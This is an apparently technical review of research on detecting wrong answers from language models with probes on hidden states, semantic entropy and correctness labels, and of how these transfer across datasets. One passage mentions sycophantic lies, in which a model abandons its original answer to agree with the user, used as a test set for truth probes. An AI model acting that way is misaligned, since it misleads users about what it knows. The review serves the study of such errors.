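Leave-one-out training combines many datasets, which makes it hard to see which ones help. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) trained a separate probe on each of six datasets and tested it on the others with the same answer format. The probes were random forests that used the middle-layer hidden state of the answer's last token. The table gives AUROC for answers by Llama2-7B. The first three datasets are multiple-choice, and the other three require short answers.

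| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on one other | Trained on both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (facts) | 0.72 | RACE 0.66, SWAG 0.55 | 0.68 |
| RACE (reading) | 0.75 | MMLU 0.67, SWAG 0.52 | 0.68 |
| SWAG (common sense) | 0.78 | MMLU 0.55, RACE 0.53 | 0.55 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.80 | SQuAD 0.67, Winogrande 0.56 | 0.66 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.80 | TriviaQA 0.73, Winogrande 0.57 | 0.74 |
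| Winogrande (common sense) | 0.78 | TriviaQA 0.55, SQuAD 0.55 | 0.57 |

Probes transfer fairly well between factual and reading-comprehension questions, but hardly at all to or from common-sense questions. The answer format can't explain this, because the answers in MMLU, RACE and SWAG are all single letters. Training a probe on two datasets helps little compared with training it on the better one alone.

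The pattern depends on the language model. With Mistral-7B, probes trained on MMLU or RACE reach 0.66 and 0.65 on SWAG, compared with 0.55 and 0.53 for Llama2-7B. These experiments show how much probe performance drops on new data, but they include no label-free score, so they don't show whether probes perform worse than MSP.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*. They used linear probes on the tokens that contain the exact answer, such as the name in a longer sentence. The probes beat existing error detectors on familiar data, but their generalisation was "skill-specific", meaning it depended on whether the new task required the same skill. According to Stacey and colleagues, who include Orgad, the probes rarely beat label-free baselines on unfamiliar datasets.

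### Is there a shared truth direction?

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the model's hidden-state space, and answers whose hidden states lie further along it get higher scores. If language models represented truth along one direction for all tasks, a probe that learned this direction would work on every task, and poor transfer would mean only that the probe had learned a different one. But if each task had its own direction, no amount of training on old tasks would reveal the direction for a new one.

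Azizian and colleagues argue for separate directions. They trained linear probes on answers to seven datasets, including trivia, biology and school mathematics, and compared the probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the similarity was below 0.5 for most pairs. It was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, and probes transferred well between these two. Across all pairs, however, similarity accounted for only 35% of the variation in how much a probe's performance dropped on the other dataset.

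Angles between weights can also be misleading. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that the hidden states in their data vary along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Weights on the remaining dimensions barely affect the scores, but they can make two similar probes look unrelated. Ying and colleagues therefore use a similarity that takes the data into account:

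similarity = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × (w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data's hidden states. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The result is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Each probe was nearly perfect on the dataset it was trained on, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores on that dataset must also do well. The measure describes successful transfer without explaining it, but it weakens the case for separate directions that rests on ordinary cosine similarity.

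Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well between five kinds of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. But probes trained on these statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. One probe trained on all the domains together did well on each. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones, even where a probe trained on one domain fails on another.

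The joint probe alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets together worked about as well as one made by adding up the weights of seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than a dedicated probe for each dataset. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly perpendicular directions can be added with little interference, so the summed probe works for all seven tasks but may be useless for an eighth. Distinguishing a shared signal from a sum of separate ones requires a test on a task left out of training.

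Such tests have given conflicting results. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) had more success in *The Confidence Manifold*. They trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, a set of claims to verify. Average AUROC was 0.66 for Qwen2-7B and 0.39 for Mistral-7B. Training on several datasets, still excluding the test dataset, raised these figures to 0.91 and 0.81. The gain was smaller for Llama-3.2-1B, from 0.62 to 0.73, and the GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05.

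Cho and colleagues argue that a probe trained on one dataset fails on another because it points in the wrong direction, not because the signal is missing. In their most striking example, probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. A score that high could partly reflect some surface difference between HaluEval's right and wrong answers.

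One likely reason for the conflict is that Cho and colleagues supplied the right and wrong answers themselves, whereas Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers, which are what a probe must judge in selective generation. *Truth is Universal* (2024), which argues for a shared truth representation, also concentrates on true and false statements and reports 94% accuracy on simple ones. There is good evidence that models represent supplied statements with some shared structure, but much less evidence that a probe can use that structure to rank a model's own answers on a new task.

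### Signals about the question and signals about the generation

Nguyen suggests that learned scores fail where probabilities succeed because a supervised estimator learns a property of the questions, so its scores should become unreliable when the questions change. Log-probability should keep working because it measures a property of the model's generation.

One of Nguyen's classifiers, trained to predict Qwen's errors on MMLU-Pro, had an AUROC between 0.663 and 0.675 on the answers of Llama and Mistral, about the same as classifiers trained on those models' own errors. It had evidently learned a kind of difficulty that the three models share rather than what each model knows.

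Another of Nguyen's scores measured how closely a question resembled entries in a store of known answers. The mix of subjects reversed the expected link between close matches and easy questions, because hard subjects such as law, where accuracy was only 16%, had closer matches. The score's AUROC was therefore worse than chance, between 0.41 and 0.43.

The account explains probes on hidden states less well. If access to the generation were enough, a probe on the answer's tokens should generalise well. Stacey and colleagues compared SAPLMA probes on different tokens, averaging results across Llama and Gemma on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA.

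| Input to the probe (PRR) | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over answer tokens | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Average over all tokens before the answer | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Access to the answer helps a probe, especially when the training data come from another task. But even the probe that averages over the answer loses half of its PRR in the leave-one-out test and falls below MSP's average of about 0.40 on the same data. A hidden state at an answer token also contains information about the question, so the probe can still learn a shortcut based on the topic or format.

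Training a probe only on signals about the generation doesn't solve the problem either. Stacey and colleagues also trained a probe on token probabilities, which MSP also uses, and found it less effective than one trained on middle-layer hidden states. Unlike MSP, which combines the probabilities by a fixed rule, a probe has to learn its rule from the training answers.

Cho and colleagues' experiment goes further by ruling out shortcuts based on the question alone. TruthfulQA supplies both correct and incorrect answers to each question, so a probe can't use the question's topic or difficulty to tell which answer is correct. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone still had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on the other datasets. What these probes learned must have depended on the answers, but it was largely specific to TruthfulQA.

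## Correctness labels as a training target

The correctness label itself may also explain poor transfer, in addition to shortcuts in the training data. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the language model, and the rule that marks answers is sometimes wrong. Suppose a model learned two dates from its training text, one from an accurate source and one from a source with a misprint. It may recall both with equal confidence and similar hidden states, yet one answer is labelled 1 and the other 0. A probe can barely tell the two apart from their hidden states. It can reduce its training error only by learning where mistakes tend to occur, for instance on topics that the model's sources covered badly, and this pattern may differ in the next dataset.

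If this explanation is right, a probe should transfer better when its target is a property of the model, such as semantic entropy, rather than a property of the world.

### How semantic entropy works

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, use a version that needs only a set of sampled answers:

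1. Sample ten answers to the question, with enough randomness that the model can give different ones.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model judges whether one answer follows from another, and two answers count as equivalent if each follows from the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. Each answer joins a group that it matches or starts a new one.
3. Take the share of the ten answers in each group as the probability of that meaning.
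4. Compute the entropy of the K shares:

semantic entropy = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + … + p_K log p_K)

If six of ten answers give 1889 as the year a tower opened, three give 1887 and one gives 1900, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The original version of semantic entropy weights each group by the model's probabilities for its answers instead of counting them.

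The score has one value per question, so right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score. It is also coarse, because ten answers can be split into groups in only 42 ways if only the group sizes count. The score therefore has at most 42 values, and many questions tie.

The calculation needs no reference answer, but it relies on the judgement of the second model, which can group answers wrongly. It also takes a lot of compute, since the language model has to write ten extra answers to every question. Kossen and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer.

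### One probe, two targets

The entropy probe is a logistic regression, which needs a target with two classes. Kossen and colleagues split the training questions into low and high entropy at the threshold that minimises the sum of squared distances between each question's entropy and the mean of its group. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61 and 1.89, a threshold between 0.33 and 1.61 gives a sum of 0.11, while one between 0 and 0.33 gives 1.38.

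The correctness probe is the same kind of logistic regression, trained on the same number of examples, but its target is whether the answer is correct. Both probes are tested on how well they rank answers by correctness, so the comparison tests the effect of the choice of target rather than the effect of training itself.

The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The models either answered as briefly as possible or wrote one complete sentence. For brief answers, the correctness labels came from F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. GPT-4 labeled the full sentences.

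On familiar data, the two targets gave similar results. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.8 points (0.028) in favour of the entropy target to 2.0 points in favour of correctness. On unfamiliar datasets, the entropy target did better in all six combinations. The table gives its lead, the standard error over datasets, and the layers each probe took its input from.

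| Model and answer length | Lead of entropy target, in AUROC points | Layers for entropy probe | Layers for correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, brief | 10.5 ± 3.5 | 28–32 | 12–16 |
| Phi-3 Mini, brief | 9.9 ± 2.9 | 21–25 | 25–29 |
| Llama-2-7B, brief | 7.7 ± 1.3 | 28–32 | 18–22 |
| Llama-2-70B, brief | 7.9 ± 3.0 | 76–80 | 75–79 |
| Llama-2-70B, sentence | 2.2 ± 0.4 | 74–78 | 76–80 |
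| Llama-3-70B, sentence | 6.2 ± 1.9 | 76–80 | 31–35 |

Kossen and colleagues call this test "leave-one-out", but they trained each probe in these averages on one dataset and tested it on the other three. All four datasets consist of factual questions, so the shift is milder than a change from answering questions to writing summaries. Training on a single dataset also makes a probe more likely to learn shortcuts. In ProbeDrift, a correctness probe trained on nine datasets transferred better to short answers than one trained on a single dataset, so the entropy target's lead might shrink if both probes were trained on a mixture of datasets.

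### Why the entropy target might transfer better

Kossen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that uncertainty is internal to the model, so it should be easier to predict from hidden states than correctness, which is external and has noisy labels. In support, they found that on familiar data, probes for high or low entropy had a clearly higher AUROC than probes for correctness.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a probe can also use shortcuts to predict entropy. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy because they allow so few different answers. Kossen and colleagues suspect that the Llama-2-7B entropy probe achieved its very high AUROC on BioASQ, even in early layers, by recognising such questions. Entropy may also be easy to predict without being a useful target, since a probe could predict it perfectly and still rank answers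 badly if entropy had little to do with correctness.

An experiment with added context gives better evidence that the probe tracks the model's uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages that contained the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had mostly been around 0.9, also fell, even though the probe had been trained only on questions without passages. They didn't run the same test on the correctness probe, so the result doesn't show that it would have failed.

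Their other suggestion is that correctness probes learn dataset-specific shortcuts, such as a subject on which the model is unusually accurate. The tie on familiar data fits this well, since shortcuts do no harm there. If marking errors had made the correctness labels too poor to learn from, the correctness probe should have lost on familiar data too. But marking errors may still have had some effect. The correctness probe was trained on the same quantity used to test it, which should have given it an advantage, and the errors may have cancelled that out.

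The two suggestions may also be connected. When the cause of an error lies outside the model, a correctness probe may be able to learn only a shortcut for predicting the error. A shortcut for predicting entropy might hold up better across datasets. Yes-or-no questions allow few distinct answers in any dataset, but the model's accuracy on them can vary greatly between datasets.

### What the comparison cannot separate

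The probes also differed in which layers they used. Kossen and colleagues chose each probe's layers by its results on familiar data, and for three of the five models the two probes used layers that were far apart. For Mistral-7B, the entropy probe used the last five layers and the correctness probe used layers from the middle. This difference probably doesn't explain all of the entropy probe's lead. With Llama-2-70B, the two probes use nearly the same layers, and the entropy probe still leads by 7.9 points on short answers. With Llama-2-7B, it also leads at a range of layers when both probes use the same one.

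For Llama-2-70B's sentences only, the two probes also had different training examples. Kossen and colleagues removed examples of middling entropy from the entropy probe's training data, which improved that probe slightly. They kept the full set for the correctness probe because filtering had not helped it. The entropy probe's lead was smallest in this case, so filtering can't account for its larger leads in the others.

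The entropy label also summarises ten answers, while the correctness label describes just one. If the model gets a question right half the time, luck can determine its correctness label. Averaging over ten answers removes much of that luck, whether or not the label uses reference answers. One could test whether this explains the entropy probe's advantage by training a probe on the share of ten sampled answers that are correct. If that probe transferred as well as the entropy probe, the advantage would come from averaging rather than from doing without reference answers. Kossen and colleagues did not include such a probe.

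The grading method could also matter. For Llama-2-70B, the lead over the correctness probe is 7.9 points on brief answers graded by word overlap and 2.2 points on sentence-length answers graded by GPT-4. More accurate grading may have helped the correctness probe, but the answer length and the filtering also changed.

### A later check on familiar data

The experiments date from mid-2024. Phillips and colleagues repeated part of the comparison in 2026 with newer, smaller models. They trained both kinds of probe on the hidden state just before the answer, using 700 questions per dataset. A language model judged the answers to supply the correctness labels. The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA, including semantic entropy computed directly from ten samples.

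| Model | Sampled semantic entropy | Entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.723 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.729 | 0.750 |

The correctness probe beat the entropy probe with all four models. It did so again on MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical questions, averaging 0.659 against 0.610. On BioASQ the averages were almost equal, at 0.721 and 0.723, and the entropy probe scored higher with three of the four models. Correctness was therefore the slightly better target on familiar data in this study. The study did not evaluate either probe on an unfamiliar dataset, so it did not test the main finding of Kossen and colleagues.

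The entropy probe outperformed a simple probability score on TriviaQA (mean AUROC 0.745 against 0.646) and BioASQ (0.723 against 0.662). That score was the average negative log-probability per token, which ranks answers as perplexity does. On MedicalQA the probability score was marginally ahead, at 0.622 against 0.610. The comparison did not include MSP, so the entropy probe may or may not beat it.

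### Confident errors

A probe trained to predict entropy also misses confident errors. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, even a perfect probe would assign that answer low uncertainty.

Phillips and colleagues found many such errors in Qwen's answers to TriviaQA. Many questions had zero or near-zero entropy, and Qwen answered some of them correctly and others incorrectly. The correctness probe gave these questions a wide range of risk scores, often with higher scores for the wrong answers. This helps explain why the probe outperformed sampled entropy with Qwen, by 0.888 to 0.844.

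With Llama, sampled entropy had the higher AUROC, at 0.884 against 0.813 for the probe. The probe also had the lower AUROC with Ministral and tied with Gemma. Each test set had only 150 questions, and the AUROCs had standard deviations of 0.025 to 0.045 under resampling, so Qwen's gap of 0.044 could be partly due to chance. Over all twelve combinations of model and dataset, sampled entropy had the higher AUROC in eight and the correctness probe in three. Confident errors are a weakness of entropy, but in this study there were seldom enough of them to bring its AUROC below the probe's.

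Correctness labels can matter more to an operator who needs a very low error rate. Suppose a model's ten samples agree on 400 of 1,000 questions, and 60 of those 400 answers are wrong. All 400 have a semantic entropy of zero, so the strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 400, with an error rate of 15%. No threshold on semantic entropy can bring the rate down to 5%. A correctness probe can give those 400 answers different scores, which lets the operator reject some and keep others.

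Phillips and colleagues show a floor of this kind for Ministral on BioASQ, where the entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate below 15% without refusing nearly every question. Across target error rates from 5% to 30%, however, sampled entropy and the correctness probe missed the target by almost the same amount on average, 7.1 and 7.3 percentage points. Averaged over the four models, the probe missed by less than entropy on TriviaQA (6.1 points compared with 8.4) but by more on BioASQ (21.5 compared with 10.9).

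Cho and colleagues report a much wider gap on TruthfulQA. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60, while correctness probes had 0.80 to 0.94. They attribute the gap to popular misconceptions that the models state with confidence. The advantage of internal signals disappeared on more ordinary questions. With Qwen2-7B on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95, and a simple classifier on hidden states scored 0.91 to 0.97.

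The gap on TruthfulQA probably overstates the problem of confident errors. The test used the dataset's own right and wrong answers to each question. Semantic entropy in its usual form gives both answers the same value, so its AUROC would be close to 0.5 even for a model that was never confidently wrong. The same pairing may explain why probes trained on entropy-based targets reportedly failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, since a probe learns to ignore the difference between two answers if their target is the same.

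A fairer comparison in the same study is with Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a probe on hidden states without correctness labels and can score two answers to the same question differently. It reached 0.85 with Mistral-7B and 0.80 with Qwen2-7B, compared with 0.92 and 0.94 for the correctness probes, and did far worse than them with two GPT-2 models. Labels therefore did add information about misconceptions on familiar data, but the poor transfer of probes trained on TruthfulQA alone shows that this information was hard to apply to other data.

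### Random and systematic marking errors

Kossen and colleagues describe correctness labels as potentially noisy, but the effect of marking errors depends on whether they are random. Let p(h) be the true chance that an answer with hidden state h is correct, and suppose the marking rule flips each mark at random with probability ε. Then

P(marked correct | h) = (1 − ε) × p(h) + ε × [1 − p(h)] = ε + (1 − 2ε) × p(h)

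As long as ε is below one half, the noisy chance rises with p(h), so a probe that learned the noisy chances perfectly would rank answers exactly as the true chances do. If one mark in ten is flipped, for example, true chances of 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.82 and 0.50. The ranking also stays the same if a strict rule such as exact match rejects a fixed share of correct answers, whatever their content.

Random label errors slow learning. In this example they shrink the differences between answers to 80% of their true size, so a probe needs roughly 1.6 times as many labels for the same precision. The loss of precision may be noticeable with only one or two thousand labels. But it affects familiar data as well as unfamiliar data, and it doesn't explain why a probe would rank answers worse than chance.

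Systematic errors are different because they depend on some feature of the answer. Suppose that 90% of a model's one-word answers are correct but the labelling rule accepts only 30% of them, while 80% of its longer answers are correct and the rule accepts 80%. A probe trained on these labels learns to give the longer answers higher confidence, even though the one-word answers are more often correct. More labels from the same rule reinforce this error. A test that uses the same rule also rewards it, so the probe can score well on familiar data.

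### Changing the marks in ProbeDrift

Stacey and colleagues tested how much the choice of marks matters by training the middle-layer SAPLMA probe on Llama's answers twice, once with marks from AlignScore and once with marks from GPT-5, which could give 0, 1 or a partial mark. The table shows PRR under different rules for marking the test answers. Each cell gives the results for familiar data, leave-one-out training, and training on several datasets from a different task, in that order.

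| Marks for training | Marks for testing | SciQ and TriviaQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.69 / 0.52 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.04 / 0.19 |
| AlignScore | ROUGE-L | 0.78 / 0.57 / 0.32 | 0.40 / −0.17 / 0.09 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.74 / 0.61 / 0.51 | 0.36 / 0.32 / 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | 0.66 / 0.56 / 0.36 | −0.08 / −0.11 / 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | ROUGE-L | 0.62 / 0.56 / 0.39 | −0.35 / −0.41 / −0.02 |
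| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.86 / 0.72 / 0.55 | 0.69 / 0.31 / 0.46 |

On PubMedQA, the only dataset with long answers in this experiment, a probe trained on GPT-5's marks has a PRR of 0.69 when scored by those marks, −0.08 by AlignScore and −0.35 by ROUGE-L. All three figures are for the same probe and the same answers, on familiar data. Random marking errors could pull 0.69 towards zero but would not turn it into −0.35, so the scoring rules must disagree systematically about which answers are good.

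The bare "yes" or "no" answers that AlignScore marks low are a likely source of the disagreement. One word may match little of the longer reference, while a judge can accept a correct "yes". A probe trained on the judge's marks might then rate the bare answers highly and score worse under AlignScore. This would be a systematic error in AlignScore, but Stacey and colleagues did not test whether it explains the result. It also does not easily explain why the probe trained on AlignScore still does moderately well by GPT-5's marks, at 0.36.

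Stacey and colleagues suggest that the judge provides a training signal that generalises better. For short answers, the evidence for this is consistent but modest. When AlignScore scores the test answers, training on the judge's labels raises PRR by 0.04 with leave-one-out training and by 0.01 across tasks. When the judge scores them, the gains are 0.11 and 0.04, but this comparison favours the judge-trained probe because the same judge supplied its training labels. On PubMedQA, where GPT-5 scores the answers, there is no gain with leave-one-out training (0.31 against 0.32) and a large one across tasks (0.46 against 0.06). Changing only the random seed moved this probe's results on SciQ by 0.07 to 0.10 in these two conditions, so results from a single dataset are not conclusive.

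Better correctness labels also didn't bring the probe up to the baseline on unfamiliar data. On SciQ and TriviaQA, MSP averages 0.64 when scored with AlignScore. The judge-trained probe averages 0.66 on familiar data but 0.56 with leave-one-out training.

### Checking the marks against people

When two rules conflict, human judgement can show which to trust. The small human check by Stacey and colleagues also covered exact match and ROUGE-L. The table gives each rule's agreement with the researcher's choices, measured by Somers' D.

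| Marking rule | SciQ | TriviaQA | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| AlignScore | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

For short answers, all the rules except exact match look sound. For XSum summaries, none does very well, and GPT-5's lead over AlignScore is uncertain. The check left out pairs for which the researcher had no preference (211 of 261 on SciQ), so the figures describe only the clear cases. It also did not include PubMedQA, where the rules conflict most.

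Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) also compared training labels in *From Signals to Transfer*, using Qwen-3-8B's answers to TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA, which has many questions about obscure entities. They trained probes on various internal features with labels from ROUGE, AlignScore or an LLM judge (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC. The test labels stayed the same when the training labels changed, but they appear to have come from the same judge, which would favour probes trained on its labels.

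Their human check is better evidence of the judge's reliability. One person marked 100 answers from each dataset, and the table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Marking rule | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| AlignScore | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

On SciQ, ROUGE-L and AlignScore do badly here, although both agreed well with the human choices in ProbeDrift. One likely reason is that Srey and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it scored about 0.5 or higher. If a correct answer scores 0.4 and a wrong one 0.1, the scores rank them correctly, but the cut-off marks both wrong. ProbeDrift avoids this error by training on the graded scores, so its AlignScore labels may be better than a kappa of 0.22 suggests. The two studies also used different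 answering models and prompts.

A judge can make systematic errors too. When Srey and colleagues checked labels for single claims in longer texts about books, Gemini had labeled all 104 claims in the sample as true. Most claims about books were true (another judge labeled 87% to 95% of them true, depending on the answering model), so a judge that accepts everything would still agree with a careful judge about nine times in ten. Its kappa would be 0, however, because it never identifies an error. Srey and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4 Mini for these texts, since a probe trained on Gemini's labels for the sample would have had no examples of a false claim.

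## Layers, token averaging, architecture and training set size

Besides deciding how to mark the answers, anyone who trains a correctness probe has to choose which layer to use, how to combine an answer's tokens, what kind of model to fit and how many labels to collect. Stacey and colleagues varied these four choices one at a time, starting from the SAPLMA network on middle-layer hidden states averaged over the answer's tokens. They tested on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, where MSP has an average PRR of about 0.40. Their results below are averages over these datasets and both models unless stated otherwise.

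### Which layer

Moving the probe from the middle layer to the last one lowers PRR only slightly on familiar data, from 0.58 to 0.52. When the probe is trained on several datasets from a different task, the same change lowers PRR from 0.25 to −0.05. An operator who tested the last-layer probe only on familiar questions would have little warning of this larger drop.

Stacey and colleagues repeated the comparison with six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives their average PRR.

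| Layer | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 before the middle | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 8 before | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 before | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 after | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 8 after | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 12 after | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

From the middle layer to the last, in-distribution PRR stays between 0.55 and 0.59, while PRR on a different task drops by three quarters. Early layers perform poorly both in-distribution and on other tasks, so an in-distribution test would rule them out.

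In-distribution data is a better guide to choosing a layer than these averages suggest. In four of the six models, the layer with the highest in-distribution PRR also has the highest PRR on a different task, and in the other two, Gemma and Falcon, it comes within 0.1 of the best. But the margins between layers are small. In Llama, the middle layer leads the one four layers later by 0.04, while changing the random seed alone moves the in-distribution result on SciQ by about 0.03. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) also reports similar scores across neighboring layers. With a Qwen model on one dataset, layers 17 to 21 all scored above 0.93 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the in-distribution data and tests on the rest.

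This plateau would be expected if some layers carry general signs of error and others carry cues specific to the dataset, since both can predict errors on familiar data. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) offers several hypotheses for why intermediate layers do better, including that they encode richer information about meaning and compress redundant information. The last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so more of its information may concern wording and format, but the ablations don't test this.

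The middle layer isn't the best choice for every model. In Qwen-2.5-3B, using the layer eight places after the middle gives a leave-one-out PRR of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for the middle layer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also found that the best layer for detecting hallucinations varied with the model and dataset. The median best layer was the 19th of 28 in Qwen3 0.6B and the 53rd or 57th of 64 in Qwen3 32B, depending on the set-up.

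### Which tokens

A probe on the average of the answer's tokens clearly outperforms a probe on the last answer token only when both are trained on a different task. Their PRRs are then 0.25 and 0.09, and averaging did better with all six models, though by only 0.01 with Falcon. The choice is harder to make from in-distribution results, where the average has a PRR of 0.58 and the last token 0.57. With leave-one-out training, the last token is slightly ahead, at about 0.31 compared with 0.29.

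In one case, the probe that does better in-distribution does worse on a different task. A probe on a randomly chosen answer token scores 0.42 in-distribution, far below the 0.57 of a probe on the last token, but on the other task it scores 0.20, more than twice the last-token probe's score. Perhaps the last token's hidden state reflects how answers in a particular dataset tend to end, but Stacey and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

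Averaging may also work less well when the model reasons before it answers, because the final answer is then a small part of the text. Srey and colleagues tested Gemma-3-12B on questions that require several facts, averaging over only the final-answer tokens. This improved some features based on hidden states but made several based on probabilities much worse.

None of these choices makes the probe work well on long answers. On PubMedQA, with AlignScore as the quality metric, leave-one-out PRR stays between −0.16 and 0.01 whatever the layer, tokens or architecture. The three-dataset averages therefore understate how well the probe works on short answers. On SciQ and TriviaQA, the middle-layer probe averages about 0.48 with leave-one-out training and 0.37 across tasks, both well below MSP's 0.66.

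### Larger probes and linear ones

The next table compares probes that all use middle-layer hidden states, including Uhead, which receives them here instead of its usual inputs.

| Probe | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (four layers) | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| SAPLMA, two layers | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| SAPLMA, five layers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
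| Uhead, one layer | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Uhead, two layers | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Linear regression, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear regression, closed form | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Closed form with ridge penalty | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Closed form after principal component analysis | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Larger networks bring no clear benefit. The five-layer SAPLMA network is best on familiar data and slightly worse than the standard network on a different task, but differences of 0.02 to 0.04 could easily be due to chance. Srey and colleagues found that nonlinear probes improved performance with weak features on familiar data but generally made transfer worse. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), linear probes often beat more elaborate detectors on familiar data, and no method did better than chance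 on unfamiliar data.

How a probe is fitted can matter more than its size. On a different task, the same linear formula scores 0.26 with weights from gradient descent and 0.05 with weights from a closed-form solution. Gradient descent improves the weights in small steps, while the closed-form solution directly computes those with the smallest squared error on the training answers. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates and the probe learns from 1,800 answers, so the closed-form solution can reproduce nearly every training mark, including incorrect marks.

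This would be a clear case of overfitting if gradient descent stopped short of the same near-perfect fit. Two results support that reading. A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, raises the closed form's score on a different task from 0.05 to 0.11, and reducing the hidden states to their principal components raises it to 0.16. But the ablations don't establish overfitting, because they don't test it directly by comparing how closely each probe fits its own training answers or by varying the number of gradient steps.

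The closed form also does badly on familiar data, at 0.39 compared with 0.52, so ordinary validation would have ruled it out. But preventing this kind of overfitting isn't enough to make a probe transfer. Azizian and colleagues used a similar penalty, with its strength tuned by cross-validation on the training set, and their probes still failed on new tasks.

### Raw hidden states and compressed features

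A probe may transfer better if its inputs contain fewer dataset-specific cues. Srey and colleagues tested 19 inputs with the same kind of linear probe, using seven datasets in three formats: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. The table gives AUROC for some of these inputs. The familiar-data column averages over five language models, while the other two columns are for Qwen-3-8B alone, so small differences across a row mean little.

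| Input to the probe | Familiar data | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over layers and tokens | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Attention to recent tokens | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Internal Variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ten highest probabilities at each token | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| SATMD distances | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
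| Covariance determinant | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Raw hidden states and attention are the most useful features on familiar data, but they become much less useful when the format changes. Internal Variance performs almost as well after the change as before. It consists of three numbers: the average entropy of the token probabilities and two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers.

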